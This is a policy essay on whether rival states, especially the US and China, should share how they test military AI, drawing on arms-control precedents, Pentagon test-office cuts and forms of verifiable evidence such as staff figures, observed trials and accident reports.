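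Sometimes secrecy protects officials more than the country. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, Moscow at first rejected intrusive inspections as a danger to its forces. Soviet political leaders later concluded that their military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass it without changing the balance of power. American negotiators had decided that they could not accept the "anytime anywhere" inspections they had demanded, so they proposed something narrower. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

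If a navy does reveal how capable its systems are, the effect on a race depends on what the rival discovers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state begins with some research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

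The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)), where *k* is a state's performance and *m* is how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, the leading state wins about 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, but about 98 per cent of the time if *m* is 20.

When two states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that one is far ahead, in which case they compete less and both can put more effort into safety. If they find that they are nearly level, each cuts safety drastically to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disaster is less likely overall when states can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

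The United States and China may be close to that exception. Both fear falling behind, according to Qi Haotian, and Hegseth's memorandum treats speed as decisive. If they published test results, each could therefore see that testing a little less would put it ahead. Describing their approval processes would not have this effect, because each would still have to guess at the other's capability.

The model covers what states know about each other's capabilities, not about each other's test practices. It also assumes that safety only reduces performance, whereas testing slows a military down but then gives it a better weapon. The model therefore leaves out the improvement that worries Horowitz and Scharre.

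A state with a technical lead might ask for something in return for that improvement. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a model in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if each side prefers it to a race. A military that publishes its test methods without conditions gives up this leverage but avoids having to negotiate.

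### The nuclear lock

The United States has helped an enemy make its weapons safer before. In the early 1960s, it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that block a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), write that Washington shared "basic designs", but Ding himself describes the Americans sharing only the general concept. Either way, the Americans withheld sensitive information about their weapons. They could do this because the early devices were simple enough to explain without it, and because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation.

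The Americans hoped to reduce the risk that a stray Soviet weapon would start a nuclear war. Nobody can say how much the information changed that risk, because nobody knows how many unauthorised launches would have happened without it.

The lock is an encouraging precedent for sharing AI testing, but an unusually easy one. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful or more accurate, so the Soviet Union gained safety with little improvement in its ability to fight. Better testing would improve both a rival's safety and its ability to fight. The idea of a lock was also useful by itself, because competent engineers who had heard of it could design one. Most engineers already know to test a ship-recognition program in fog, but they would learn more from the simulator, the images and the list of earlier testers' mistakes, all of which a cautious navy would keep secret.

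American nuclear cooperation with China lasted much longer and covered more subjects. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s the two countries worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. The United States was the leader in all of these fields, and China was a latecomer eager to learn. In such a relationship, the less advanced side makes most of the improvement.

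In 2016 the American and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped bring experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026. A government can stop attending meetings when relations sour, but the other side keeps what it has already learned.

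### Sharing only the outlines

Sharing only high-level procedures, as Horowitz and Scharre suggested, would largely avoid both drawbacks. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about AI more broadly. Drawing on the case of the nuclear locks, it suggests that Washington may do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

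Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They judge shared protocols and research on verifying compliance to be easier than shared infrastructure or joint work on evaluations. Protocols consist mostly of what everyone already knows, so a state can share them without revealing anything sensitive or giving its rival an advantage. Publishing a procedure also avoids a risk of joint evaluations, which may give the rival's experts privileged access to the model and the test equipment, and they could tamper with either.

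However, a protocol containing only what everyone knows teaches little. A rival that learns which admiral signs the approval form still does not know how to find the fault that appears in fog, so its own ships remain as accident-prone as before. It also gets less reassurance, because it cannot tell whether the admiral allows one error in a thousand or one in four. In the example of the careless rival, suppose an outline of procedures lowered the yearly chance of an accident only from 4 per cent to 3.9, and added only 25 units of harm in a war. Sharing would still do more good than harm, but the net gain would shrink from 15 units to 0.75. That may be reason enough to publish, since the outline would do so little harm, but it would hardly slow a race, and it might achieve even less if the rival does not believe the outline.

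States could do better by choosing which tests to describe in detail. Some tests are mainly meant to prevent accidents, such as checks that a drone boat turns back at a border, obeys an order to stop, or holds its fire when it loses contact with its operator. Sharing detailed methods for these tests would help a rival avoid incidents that both sides fear, but would do much less to help it sink ships. These methods are the closest equivalent in AI testing to the nuclear lock. For civilian AI, Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that rivals could cooperate on testing whether a model produces false or biased content, but not on testing its skill at cyberattacks.

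Sharing even these tests carries some risk, because an enemy that knew exactly what makes a drone boat stop could try to stop it during a battle. So a navy might publish how it tests the stop order under radio jamming, including how many trials it runs and what it counts as a failure, but it would have to keep secret the jamming frequencies and strength that make the boat stop.

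## Would a rival believe what is shared?

A written test procedure alone gives a rival little reason to believe that the tests are carried out, because a military that skips them can publish the same document. Evidence that a careless military would find hard to produce, such as a large test staff or a frank accident report, is more convincing. Governments have made similar disclosures about weapons law, biology and the arms trade for decades, but there is little sign that these have reassured rivals.

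### Why a written procedure is weak evidence

A published policy is evidence of careful testing only if a careless military would be less likely to publish one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner in Beijing thinks there is an even chance that the navy with the ship-recognition program tests it seriously. Suppose also that nine in ten serious navies would publish a test policy, and eight in ten careless ones would too, since a few officials can write one in a few weeks. When the policy appears, the planner should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). If the navy instead offered something that nine in ten serious navies but only three in ten careless ones could produce, the estimate would rise to 75 per cent.

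The planner also can't see whether anyone follows the policy. The navy might follow it for most systems and waive it for the urgent ones, which are the ones a rival worries about.

An honest test report on military software may describe a version that is no longer in service. A foreign intelligence service can photograph a missile at a test range and later recognise the same type on a ship, but it cannot tell from outside whether a patrol ship is running the software that passed its trials in March or a version that engineers retrained in June. Policy may require new trials after retraining, but a rival would have to take that on trust too.

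If the navy builds on a commercial general-purpose model, the model's developer may have done most of the testing, with ordinary customers in mind. The navy's published procedure would cover only the last stage of testing. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models would leave the Pentagon relying heavily on the developers' own tests, so a rival would have to trust the companies as well.

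The case for publishing rests more on domestic scrutiny. Officials find it harder to drop a public rule quietly, because auditors can compare what a military does with what it promised and legislators can demand an explanation. Few of them will be trying to reassure China, but Chinese analysts can read their findings. Because this scrutiny depends on auditors and legislators being free to criticise the military in public, a published rule would be less credible coming from Beijing or Moscow than from Washington.

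### The record of legal weapons reviews

Horowitz and Scharre modeled their proposal on legal weapons reviews. More than 170 states have joined the 1977 treaty that requires such reviews, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them, according to a 2019 count that Buchan (2026) cites in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. Others may conduct reviews without disclosing them. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

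The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute asked governments how they conduct their legal reviews of new weapons, to build confidence and encourage more states to comply. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, set out the procedures of nine states: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe. No two of these are military rivals, so the compendium could do little to ease tensions between rivals.

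The accounts describe procedure in some detail but report almost no outcomes. The United States classifies its review records, while Belgium and the Netherlands limit access to officials who need to know. The U.S. Department of Defense published its own answers to the institute's questions, but its policy does not generally specify what information a reviewing lawyer must consider. A foreign reader learns that a lawyer must approve a ship-recognition program, but not whether the lawyer must see its error rate in fog.

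The Dutch account includes slightly more detail. Reviewers there had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions, which suggests that the reviews are more than a formality, yet doesn't identify any weapon. A military could publish a similar figure for AI, such as the share of systems that failed their first trials, without revealing much secret information. A rival could not check the figure, but would at least learn whether the testers ever reject a system.

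Nobody appears to have measured whether any of this reassured another government, though it has helped governments learn from each other. Australia convened expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts presented their national practices at the Geneva meeting, including those for AI-enabled systems. Such meetings can spread good practice even if the participants never doubted one another.

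### Annual returns on biology and the arms trade

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The current forms cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants.

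Until 2021, no more than half of the members sent a return in any year (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, *BWC confidence-building measures*, 2024). The number has since risen, to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024 (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025). The convention's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), had received 108 returns by 12 September 2025, when there were 189 members. Almost four decades after the exchange began, about four in ten members still send nothing in a typical year.

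Many returns also contain little that others can use. On the cover page, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. No international body has the job of analysing the answers, and it is unclear how much governments use them. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which only 31 were public. CBW Events notes broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to judge whether a state is complying.

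Drawing partly on earlier research, Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. But the 53 experts they interviewed, 38 of them from national delegations, generally thought the returns contributed to their purpose despite major obstacles. Many delegates said that gathering the information had helped them understand their own country's laboratories and biosecurity. An annual return on AI testing might similarly help a defence ministry that does not know which of its units test what.

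Forms for reporting on AI testing would also face a problem that has held up reform of the biological forms. Simpler forms might attract more submissions but provide less information, while more demanding ones might discourage states from reporting.

The UN asks governments to report their imports and exports of major weapons each year to its Register of Conventional Arms. More than 120 states reported in the early 2000s, but only 40 had done so by the end of August 2022, according to UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute. Late reports seem to have raised that total, since slides on Arms Trade Treaty reporting appear to show that the register has recently received 60 to 80 reports a year, still far below the earlier level. In January 2026 the United States listed the register among the international bodies it intended to leave, The Independent reported.

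The register has had some success with exporters. By 2022 all of the 20 largest, which account for about 98 per cent of the trade, had published information on their exports through the register or the Arms Trade Treaty, up from only a handful 30 years earlier. But in their reports for 2022, just four states listed weapons they had bought from their own factories. When a state reports an export, others can compare it with what the importer reports. No other government has a record of how a navy tested its own software, so a report on AI testing would be harder to check.

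### The United States since 2025

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983, after soldiers in Vietnam died holding jammed rifles. The office oversees trials that the armed services run, and its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

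Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. The services would still run their own trials. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

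Critics doubted that saving money was the whole reason. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile shield, had partly triggered the order. In October 2025, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous". By May 2026 the department had still not given Congress an analysis to justify the cuts, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

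The office has since regained some of its staff. The authorised civilian posts in GAO's table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Warren's letter gives a starting figure of 126, which probably explains reports that the office lost nearly 100 posts. By January, the group that assesses cyber security had nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare group had five of its original 19. Congress also passed a law requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

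In late July 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's annual reports on weapons trials from its public website. The department told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*).

The worry about publishing results is reasonable, since a rival who compares several years of reports may find a pattern in faults that seem harmless in any one of them. It is less persuasive for very old reports, and removing the files kept little from a determined reader, because many stayed online for anyone who had the address and POGO, an American watchdog group, has archived copies. The department has not said whether future reports will be public. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, but the passage quoted in Warren's letter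 does not mention a website.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy applies a similar preference for speed to software. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth's view that slow testing is itself a risk has some force, because troops must fight with worse systems while they wait for better ones. But the strategy puts the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in charge of "eliminating blockers", as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes in *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The same office publishes the department's frameworks for testing AI. Unless officials also publish the waivers they grant, a foreign reader of those frameworks cannot tell which systems went through the tests.

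Someone in Beijing who read only the Pentagon's formal rules would have missed most of this, because the test office kept its legal duties while its civilian posts fell by about half. But anyone could follow the change within months, because the office's duties were public and Congress and its auditors could measure the department against them. American openness has therefore given rivals credible information about testing since 2025, though much of it is alarming.

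### Evidence that is harder to fake

**Budgets and staff.** A state could publish how many people test its military AI, what they cost and how many systems they cover. For example, GAO's figures show that the American test office had about three weapons programmes on its list for every civilian post before the 2025 order, nearly six just after it, and just under four by January 2026 if the list had not changed. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors, but a rival can learn more from them than from a policy document, and they reveal nothing about any weapon. However, a government with a secret defence budget could invent its numbers, and a real test staff does little good if commanders ignore it. The United States publishes such figures for Congress, but no state appears to have offered them to a rival as reassurance about military AI.

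An independent auditor with access to secret files can publish a judgment without the evidence. In December 2025, GAO found that the test policies covering most American spending on weapons largely lacked good practices, such as involving testers early. The Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren. This kind of audit reveals few secrets, but its credibility depends on the auditor's independence. Even in the United States, the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter in the summer of 2026, Responsible Statecraft reported. A foreign or jointly appointed auditor would be more convincing, but would need access to files that militaries guard closely. No government appears to have proposed such an auditor for military AI.

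**Observed or joint trials.** Visitors who watch a trial can see that it took place and whether the system passed, but they would need to see many trials to confirm a low error rate. If a drone boat turns back at a border in all of 20 independent trials, observers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. To be as confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, they would need to see about 3,000 trials without a failure.

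The host could run that many trials of an image-recognition program on a computer in an afternoon, but it could choose easy images or ones the program had already seen in training. The visitors could bring their own images, though these might reveal what their side knows about the host's ships. To help show that the software did not change later, the host could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the program that changes if anyone alters the program. The visitors could not work out the program from this code, and they could use it to check the copy on a ship only if the host let them examine that copy.

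Trials reveal more than documents do, though a host could limit what is revealed by showing only tests meant to prevent accidents. Australia, Britain and the United States have held joint AI trials, but no state appears to have invited a rival to one.

A visit to a test centre would let foreign officers question the testers and see whether they have working equipment and enough people. The host could protect its secrets by covering sensitive machines and choosing the route, but it could hide an idle laboratory the same way. Repeated visits at short notice would be harder to stage, but militaries would also be more reluctant to accept them. The 2026 REAIM text suggests visits in general terms, but none of its endorsers appears to have offered a rival a tour of a site where it tests military AI.

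After an accident, a state could issue a report explaining what failed, which systems it had withdrawn and when it would test them again. A rival can check part of the report against its own observations. If a navy blames a border crossing on faulty software and promises to keep its drone boats in harbour until it has fixed the fault, satellites can show whether the boats stay there. The rival may still suspect that "malfunction" is an excuse for a deliberate probe. It would have more reason to believe the explanation if the navy had previously reported accidents nobody else had noticed, since the navy had no need for an excuse in those cases.

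These reports give away more secret information than staff figures do, because they reveal a real fault. The navy could hold back the technical details until it had repaired the software, but it would have to disclose enough early on to calm the crisis. The 2024 white paper makes suggestions on investigating accidents, but no government appears to have offered to report its military AI accidents to a rival.
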